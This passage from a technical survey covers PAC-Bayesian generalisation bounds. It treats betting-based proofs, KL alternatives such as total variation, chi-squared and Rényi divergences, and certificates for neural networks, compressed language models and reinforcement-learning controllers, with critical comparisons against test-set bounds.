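Multiplying out the n factors gives 2ⁿ products. A product that takes the first term k times has the coefficient w^k(1 − w)^(n−k), which is at most (k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k) whatever w is. Apart from the coefficient, each product has mean 1, because ℓᵢ(h)/r and (1 − ℓᵢ(h))/(1 − r) both have mean 1 and the examples are independent. Hence

E_S[W*(h)] ≤ Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k) ≤ 2√n.

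This is the sum that Maurer estimated for the kl bound. The change of measure with f = ln W* now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

E_Q[ln W*(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Any lower bound on ln W*(h) turns this into a bound on the risk. Choosing w = R̂(h) and using the concavity of the logarithm gives ln W*(h) ≥ n kl(R̂(h), R(h)), which implies the kl bound. The two sides are equal for zero-one losses. For other losses the log wealth can be larger, and the kl bound discards the difference.

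To bring in the variance, take the stake β = −a with 0 < a < 1, and use the inequality

ln(1 + ax) ≥ ax − a²x²/(2(1 − a)), for x ≥ −1,

with x = R(h) − ℓᵢ(h). The squares of x add up to n(V̂(h) + (R(h) − R̂(h))²). By Pinsker's inequality, the average of (R(h) − R̂(h))² under Q is at most b/2 on the same event. Therefore

a(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ b + a²(V̂(Q) + b/2)/(2(1 − a)),

and the best a gives the variance bound. The learner can choose a after seeing the data, since W*(h) already covers every stake. Jang and colleagues also reach an empirical Bernstein bound without a separate bound on the variance.

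### Paying only for the weight that moves

The other ingredient of the general theorem is the KL divergence. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with a divergence that depends on how much weight the posterior moves. Let ρ(h) = Q(h)/P(h) and g(h) = R(h) − R̂(h). Then

E_Q[g] = E_P[g] + E_P[(ρ − 1)g].

The first term is easy to control, because P does not depend on the data. In the second, predictors whose weight has not changed contribute nothing. Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the product (ρ − 1)g by a function of ρ − 1 plus a multiple of exp(ng²/4), and use the betting argument to limit the prior average of the exponential. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all Q,

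R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (√2 D(Q, P) + 2 + √ln(2√n/δ))/√n, where D(Q, P) = E_P[|ρ − 1| √ln(1 + 2n(ρ − 1)²/δ²)].

The total variation distance T between Q and P is half the prior average of |ρ − 1|. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set, so it never exceeds 1. The new divergence satisfies

D(Q, P) ≤ √(8T KL(Q‖P)) + 2T√ln(1 + 2n/δ²),

so the leading term of the bound is of order √(T KL(Q‖P)/n), up to logarithms. (Kuzborskij and colleagues print a smaller coefficient in the last term. It fails for a point-mass posterior under a prior on two equally likely predictors when n is large, but the rate stays the same.)

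This helps, for example, when the prior puts almost all its weight on one predictor and gives a second one probability 0.01e^(−20,000), while the posterior gives the second predictor probability 0.01. Then KL(Q‖P) is 200 but T is only 0.01, so their product is 2. With 100,000 examples and an overall failure probability of 0.05, the limits on R(Q) − R̂(Q) are as follows.

| Bound | Limit on the gap |
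|---|---|
| Square-root form of the kl bound | 0.032 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues | 0.025 |
| Square-root form, applied to two parts of Q | 0.010 |

The last row uses only the classical bound. Any posterior Q is a mixture of two distributions. One has weight 1 − T and density proportional to the smaller of P and Q; call it Q₀. The other has weight T and density proportional to the excess of Q over P; call it Q₁. Direct calculation gives

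KL(Q₀‖P) ≤ ln(1/(1 − T)) and KL(Q₁‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖P)/T + 1 + ln(1/T).

The classical bound holds for Q₀ and Q₁ on the same event as for Q, and risks average linearly over a mixture. The gap for Q is therefore at most 1 − T times the limit for Q₀ plus T times the limit for Q₁. The second product contains

T√(KL(Q‖P)/(2nT)) = √(T KL(Q‖P)/(2n)),

which is the new rate. Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that KL is a suboptimal measure of complexity. The mixture argument supports a narrower conclusion, that it is wasteful to apply the square-root bound to the whole posterior at once when most of the weight has not moved.

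Neither method helps much in the running example. At n = 1,000, the terms of the new bound that do not depend on Q add up to 0.152, more than the entire gap of 0.117 in the square-root form. The total variation distance between the ten-parameter Gaussian posterior and its prior is also almost exactly 1, because the posterior occupies a region where the prior puts hardly any weight. The distance is usually close to 1 when training has concentrated the posterior far from the prior.

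Kuzborskij and colleagues also bound the log wealth with their divergence, which gives variance and kl versions of the bound. The complexity term is then of order √T KL(Q‖P), up to logarithms. In the square-root regime this is looser than their first bound by a factor of T^(−1/4), and they leave open whether one can remove this factor.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

An older alternative uses powers of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[ρ²] − 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

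E_Q[g] ≤ √((χ²(Q‖P) + 1) E_P[g²]).

For a fixed h, the mean of g(h)² is at most 1/(4n), so Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((χ²(Q‖P) + 1)/(4nδ)).

The proof needs only a finite variance, not an exponential moment, so chi-squared bounds are popular for unbounded losses. They are poor for bounded losses. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the chi-squared margin by 10, whereas the same change raises the square-root margin in the running example only from 0.117 to 0.126. The chi-squared margin also grows quickly with the KL divergence, because χ²(Q‖P) + 1 is at least exp(KL(Q‖P)). A KL divergence of 20 makes the margin larger than 1,500.

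Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, state a bound for losses in [0, 1] with ln(2/δ) instead of 1/δ:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(ln(2/δ) √(χ²(Q‖P) + 1)/(2n)).

Their proof wrongly assumes that an inequality that holds with probability 1 − δ for each predictor also holds with that probability for all predictors at once. A logarithmic dependence on δ is still possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of exp(ng²) is at most √2/δ. Jensen's inequality then bounds the prior average of g⁴, which gives their formula with ln(e + √2/δ)/n in place of ln(2/δ)/(2n). For a KL divergence of 20, the margin is still at least 8.7, so the bound is vacuous.

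The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 takes the logarithm of such a power:

D_α(Q‖P) = ln(E_P[ρ^α])/(α − 1).

It is never smaller than KL(Q‖P) and tends to it as α falls to 1. A corollary by Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, limits the gap for losses in [0, 1] to

(((α − 1)/α) D_α(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + c_α)/√(2n), where c_α = ln 2 + (1/2) ln(πα/(α − 1)) + α/(4(α − 1)).

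The bound depends logarithmically on δ, but both the logarithm and the divergence are outside the square root. Even if D_α were no larger than 20 in the running example, the best α, about 1.14, would give a margin of 0.219, nearly twice that of the square-root bound.

### Bounding the probability of failure

Liu and colleagues derive their inequalities from the data-processing inequality, as Guan and colleagues did in 2025. Suppose that a bound fails with probability at most q when the predictor is drawn from P, independently of the sample, and with probability p when the learner draws it from Q. If we record only whether the bound failed, each joint distribution of sample and predictor reduces to a Bernoulli distribution. The divergence between the two Bernoulli distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the joint distributions.

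With the KL divergence, the result is kl(p, q) ≤ E_S[KL(Q‖P)]. If the average divergence is 20 and the learner wants p ≤ 0.05, then q has to be about e^(−404). For a drawn predictor with an empirical risk of 0.05, the Chernoff bound at that level limits the risk only to 0.447. The price is roughly KL/δ, because KL controls only the mean of the log density ratio, which could be 400 on one draw in twenty. A Rényi divergence restricts such extremes. It is enough to choose q so that

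ln(1/q) = D_α + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ),

where D_α is now the divergence between the two joint distributions.

Liu and colleagues work out the inequality for many divergences. For KL and chi-squared they recover the best known results, and for several others they obtain tighter ones. One new inequality says that for every γ

p ≤ γq + E[max(ratio − γ, 0)],

where "ratio" is the density ratio of the learner's joint distribution to the independent one, and the expectation is under the independent one. An older lemma has, as its second term, the probability under the learner's distribution that the ratio exceeds γ. The new term is smaller because it counts only the excess over γ.

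They also prove that the data-processing step is the best possible way to use an f-divergence (the family that includes KL and chi-squared) to bound the probability of an event. This optimality does not extend to the generalisation bounds, because turning the inequalities into explicit guarantees may loosen them. Liu and colleagues say the practical implications are not yet clear.

Guan and colleagues use the same argument to derive their bound for finite classes. To cover every predictor, they consider a learner that always picks the one that violates the Chernoff bound most. The density ratio is then 1/P(h), which is at most 1/P_min, and letting α tend to infinity gives p ≤ q/P_min. If the prior is uniform over M predictors, this becomes p ≤ Mq. This is the union bound, because q bounds the average of the M failure probabilities and so Mq bounds their sum.

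The argument can also give the union bound with unequal weights. The reference distribution stays uniform, but the Chernoff bound for h is now allowed to fail with probability at most P(h)δ. The average failure probability is then at most δ/M, and multiplying by M gives δ.

Langford's question about spread-out posteriors therefore remains open. For such a posterior, letting α tend to infinity replaces the average log ratio with the largest possible one, and the guarantee covers the risk of a single predictor drawn from the posterior instead of the Gibbs risk.

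### Dividing the sample into blocks

A bound in expectation can also avoid comparing the prior with a posterior that depends on the whole sample. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, split the sample into blocks. Let Q_j be the distribution of the learner's output given only block j, averaged over the other blocks. For losses in [0, 1],

kl(E_S[R̂(Q)], E_S[R(Q)]) ≤ (1/n) Σ_j E_S[KL(Q_j‖P)].

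Their example is a learner who estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 by the sample average. The output is a single point, so the ordinary divergence is infinite under a continuous prior. But given just one training example, the output is still random. With blocks of one training example and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/n centred at the true mean, the divergences sum to about 0.5, so the right side is about 0.0005 at n = 1,000. This prior is legitimate, but the learner cannot compute it because it depends on the unknown true mean.

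Frey and colleagues prove that the improvement does not always carry over to high-probability bounds. In their counterexample, no such bound can both depend logarithmically on δ and shrink faster than 1/ln n whenever the expected version shrinks like 1/√n.

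## What the bounds certify for neural networks

Evaluating the classical bounds on a trained network requires only computing a training error and the divergence of the posterior from the prior, but this divergence tends to be large. With 60,000 training examples and a divergence of 60,000, the kl bound is at least 0.63, even if the posterior makes no training errors. A network with a million weights reaches that divergence if each weight contributes 0.06 on average.

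### The first bounds for deep networks

John Langford and Rich Caruana obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. They centred a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights and set each weight's variance by testing how far it could move before the training error rose by about a percentage point. This test fails in a large network because most single weights have almost no effect on the error. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) also uses a Gaussian posterior, but finds its means and variances by gradient descent on a bound.

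Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the random weights from which training starts, which do not depend on the data. If it were centred at zero, the random weights alone would add about 118,000 to the divergence for a network with one layer of 600 hidden units, at the prior variance where the search begins. All weights have the same prior variance, which they choose after training from the values 0.1e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, .... A union bound gives the jth value a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. Near the start of the search j is about 370, so choosing the variance after training adds only 12 to the divergence.

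The zero-one loss has no useful gradient, so gradient descent minimises the Pinsker form of the bound with a logistic loss, which is smooth and never below the zero-one loss. The final certificate remains valid because it uses the zero-one loss and exact inversion of kl. Dziugaite and Roy could not compute R̂(Q) exactly for such a network, so they drew 150,000 sets of weights from Q and bounded R̂(Q) from their errors, which added less than 0.002. The failure probability is 0.025 for the PAC-Bayesian bound and 0.01 for the sampling, or 0.035 in total.

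The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. The errors in the table are those of the randomised network.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q‖P) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
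| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |

The bounds are five to six times the test error, and almost all of the excess comes from the divergence. For the first network, removing every logarithmic term would lower the bound by less than 0.001. Certifying a risk of 0.05 at the same training error would require a divergence of about 300 instead of 5,144.

The number of weights matters less than one might expect. The last network has seven times as many weights as the second, but its divergence is only 1.5 times as large. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131. (They report a bound of 1.35 for this case, which is the margin from Pinsker's inequality. Exact inversion gives 0.989, which is just as useless for a network that errs half the time.)

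### Training the prior on part of the data

Two years later, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019) trained networks by minimising PAC-Bayesian bounds, including the refined Pinsker form of the kl bound. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, they reported a bound of about 0.023 on MNIST, with a test error of about 0.014.

In 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors trained the prior on part of the sample and the posterior on all of it. With half of MNIST's 60,000 training images used to train the prior and δ = 0.035, their bound was 0.0279 for a fully connected network and 0.0155 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound was 0.1667 for a 15-layer network with 70 per cent of the data used to train the prior.

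Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that this is a needlessly complicated way to obtain a test-set bound. If further training barely moves the posterior, one could keep the network at the centre of the prior and use the remaining examples as a test set. They calculated the bound this would have given in 14 published cases, again with δ = 0.035, and it was tighter than the PAC-Bayesian bound in 13. The table gives seven of them.

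| Data and network | Examples in the bound | Test error | PAC-Bayesian bound | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.077 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 0.261 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0202 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, half for the prior | 30,000 | 0.1688 | 0.1954 | 0.1744 |
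| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70 per cent for the prior | 18,000 | 0.1490 | 0.1667 | 0.1560 |

The test-set bounds are hypothetical. They assume that the network would have made the same proportion of errors on the examples in the bound as it made on a separate test set. (The CIFAR-10 rows also assume 60,000 training images, whereas the standard training set has 50,000. Correcting this raises those test-set bounds by less than 0.001.)

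Electricity is the one exception among the 14. Even with zero divergence, a kl bound of 0.223 on 18,124 examples requires a training error of about 0.210 or less. The test error was higher, at 0.221, so the posterior had probably learned something from the examples used to compute the bound. This apparently did not happen on CIFAR-10, where García-Pérez and colleagues remark that the posteriors barely differ from their priors and predict no better. They therefore leave data-dependent priors out of their own work.

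### The case for using every example

The argument for these certificates is that the learner gains from training on every example. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, using four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. They trained one network on 90 per cent of the data and used the rest to compute a test-set bound, then trained a randomised network on all the data and computed a kl bound. They repeated the comparison after discarding up to 98 per cent of the data at random.

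With the full data, the PAC-Bayesian certificates and the test-set bounds were close. When at least 75 per cent of the data was removed, the certificates were clearly tighter. In the most extreme cases on Spambase and Bioresponse, the test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the certificates were below 0.2 on Spambase and below 0.5 on Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that self-certified learning, which uses all the data both to train a predictor and to certify it, works for small samples.

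Much of this advantage comes from the small test sets. Discarding 98 per cent of Spambase leaves 92 examples, of which 9 are for testing. A network that classified all 9 correctly would still have a binomial-tail bound of 0.31. If half of the 92 had been held out and the network had made four errors on them, the bound would have been 0.20, about the same as the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20 per cent held out, but that is only 18 examples.

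They also tried several shares of the data for the prior, from 50 to 80 per cent, and kept the one with the best certificate. This selection requires a union bound, which adds 0.03 to the right side of the kl inequality for four shares and 46 examples in the bound.

As the 30-example experiment of Foong and colleagues showed, using every example can produce a better predictor without producing a better guarantee.

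### Recent figures without a trained prior

The certificates are much weaker if the prior must be fixed without data. In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues reported bounds for Gaussian priors centred on random weights, with δ = 0.025. Their best bounds on the classification error are 0.315 for the ten MNIST digits and 0.738 for CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 0.9.

Part of their improvement comes from correcting the training loss. In one MNIST run, the bounded cross-entropy loss used for training averaged 0.058, while the zero-one loss averaged 0.207. An objective that uses the smaller loss gives too little weight to errors relative to the divergence, so they multiply the gradient of the training loss by a running estimate of the ratio between the two losses. This lowered the MNIST bound from 0.356 to 0.325, and adjusting the weight on the divergence lowered it to 0.315.

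The CIFAR-10 result is for a network with only 9,946 weights. A wider network with 315,722 weights gave a bound of 0.758, and García-Pérez and colleagues report that networks of nine or more layers give vacuous bounds under such priors. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. This claim can be true only for priors fixed without data, since the bound of 0.1667 came four years earlier. For MNIST, Ujváry and colleagues obtained bounds of about 0.20 in 2023, lower than 0.315, using Gaussian posteriors and also no data for the prior.

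*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* reports tighter certificates of 0.088 to 0.103 for six image classifiers, with δ = 0.05. It places the prior on distributions of data instead of on weights. Its deep convolutional networks had test errors of 0.008 to 0.010, so their certificates are about ten times the test error. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds stay below 0.23 for up to 2.4 million weights, so classical bounds on weights are not always vacuous at 100,000 weights or more, although the Dirichlet-process paper presents them that way.

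### Compressed networks and language models

Another way to keep the divergence small is to compress the trained network. Suppose that a code fixed in advance describes the compressed network in L bits. A prior can give that network probability 2^(−L), and the posterior is a point mass on it, so the divergence is L ln 2. If the network makes no training errors and we ignore the small confidence term, the kl bound becomes

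R(h) ≤ 1 − 2^(−L/n).

The bound is below one half only if the description has fewer bits than there are training examples. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, the description must therefore be smaller than about 150 kilobytes, whereas four million weights stored at 32 bits each take 16 megabytes. Wenda Zhou and co-authors gave the first non-vacuous bound at this scale in 2019, using standard compression methods. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors tightened such bounds in 2022 with a prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that these bounds are tight without using any data to choose the prior, but they credit the compression heuristic rather than PAC-Bayesian theory.

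Language models raise two further problems. Their log loss is unbounded, and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document depend on one another. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) describes how Lotfi and co-authors dealt with both in 2024. They bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which gives every token a minimum probability. With 50,000 possible tokens and a weight of 0.1 on the uniform part, for example, the loss is at most about 13.1. To handle the dependence, they first treated each document as one example. Later they treated each token as an example and replaced the inequality for independent data with Azuma's inequality, which allows each token to depend on those before it.

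Counting tokens makes n much larger. A language model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute trains on roughly 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, its description takes 0.2 bits per token, whatever the size of the model. The number of bits per token rises if the model grows while the data stay fixed. At the same precision, a model with a billion weights trained on 2 billion tokens would take 2 bits per token.

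*Requential Coding* (2026) avoids this increase by compressing a model through self-generated training data instead of rounding its weights. For models trained for one pass over 2 billion tokens, its bounds fall along with the true test loss as the models grow. Bounds from 4-bit rounding were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data, even under the idealised assumption that rounding does no damage.

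*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to language models that learn from tasks whose answers a program can check. The usual independence assumption fails in this setting because the data depend on the model being trained. Training changes only a very small set of added parameters to keep the description short.

The choice of classical bound can still matter in such work. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compared several of these bounds on language models that judge the safety of other systems' outputs, and found that a generalised form of Catoni's bound was the tightest on average. Ignoring constants, the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every β is at best as tight as the bound obtained by inverting kl exactly.

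All of these certificates cover the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that they need not hold for the original model, which is usually the one in use.

### A certificate for a robot's controller

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) computed PAC-Bayesian certificates for reinforcement learning in five simulated walking and running tasks. They trained a controller, froze it and recorded 100 episodes of its behaviour. A second network learned from these recordings to predict the controller's return, the total reward with later rewards discounted. The certificate bounds the squared error of those predictions, with δ = 0.025. The priors came from the recursive method of Wu and colleagues.

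The certificates correlated with the errors measured on another 100 episodes. For recursive bounds on well-trained controllers, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in almost every task. With six stages, the recursive bound was about as tight as the non-recursive bounds with twice the data.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than the word "certificate" suggests, because a controller that reliably falls over can have a very predictable return. The test-set bound can be applied directly to the failure rate. No failures in 100 independent episodes would limit that rate to 0.036 at the same δ. The returns measured at different moments of one episode also overlap, so they are not independent. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only some of them, which reduces the dependence but does not remove it.

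### From the randomised network to the deterministic one

Most of the certificates above, apart from those for compressed models, bound the average risk over random weights. In practice, people usually want one fixed network, typically the one at the mean of the posterior. In one of García-Pérez and colleagues' MNIST runs, the randomised network had a test error of 0.163 and a bound of 0.335, while the network at the mean had a test error of 0.096. The bound does not cover the network at the mean, because a Gaussian posterior gives that single point probability zero, so its risk could take any value without changing R(Q).

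A network with two weights shows how the posterior mean can fail. Let its output be w₁w₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, but their mean is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. A posterior split equally between the two could have zero risk while the network at its mean did no better than guessing.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify exactly what the change from the randomised network to the mean costs. Write w̄ for the mean weights. Then

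R(w̄) − R̂(w̄) = [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [(R(w̄) − R(Q)) − (R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q))].

The classical bound controls the first bracket. The second compares the difference in loss between the mean network and the randomised one on new data with the same difference on the training data. If averaging the weights helps equally on both, the second bracket is zero, and switching to the mean network adds nothing to the bound.

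To limit the second bracket for all posterior means in a given region, the proof assumes that the loss and the network's outputs are smooth functions. The limit depends on the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so it is smaller where small changes in the weights barely affect the outputs. It shrinks to zero as n grows, whereas an earlier argument by Arindam Banerjee and co-authors, based on how confidently a network classifies each example, leaves a term that does not shrink to zero.

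The resulting bound is not yet useful for networks. Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated it on MNIST for networks with one hidden layer, and it equals 1 at the true sample size. A competing bound from Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj also equals 1 in this experiment, although Biggs and Guedj had obtained non-vacuous values for such networks in 2022. To compare the two bounds, Lemire Paquin and colleagues set the sample size n to between 6 billion and 100 billion and replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen in training. The new bound then grew more slowly with network width than Biggs and Guedj's, but the test error did not grow with width.

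There are other ways to certify a fixed network. The single-draw version of the bound covers one network drawn from Q, if the user keeps the first draw. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) avoids using a divergence between weights. It classifies new inputs by their nearest neighbours among the features that a network has learned. The certificate for the network combines this simpler classifier's error on held-out data, the agreement between the classifier and the network, and the stability of training. Because this method needs held-out data, the natural comparison is with a test-set bound on the fixed network, which requires neither a posterior nor smoothness.
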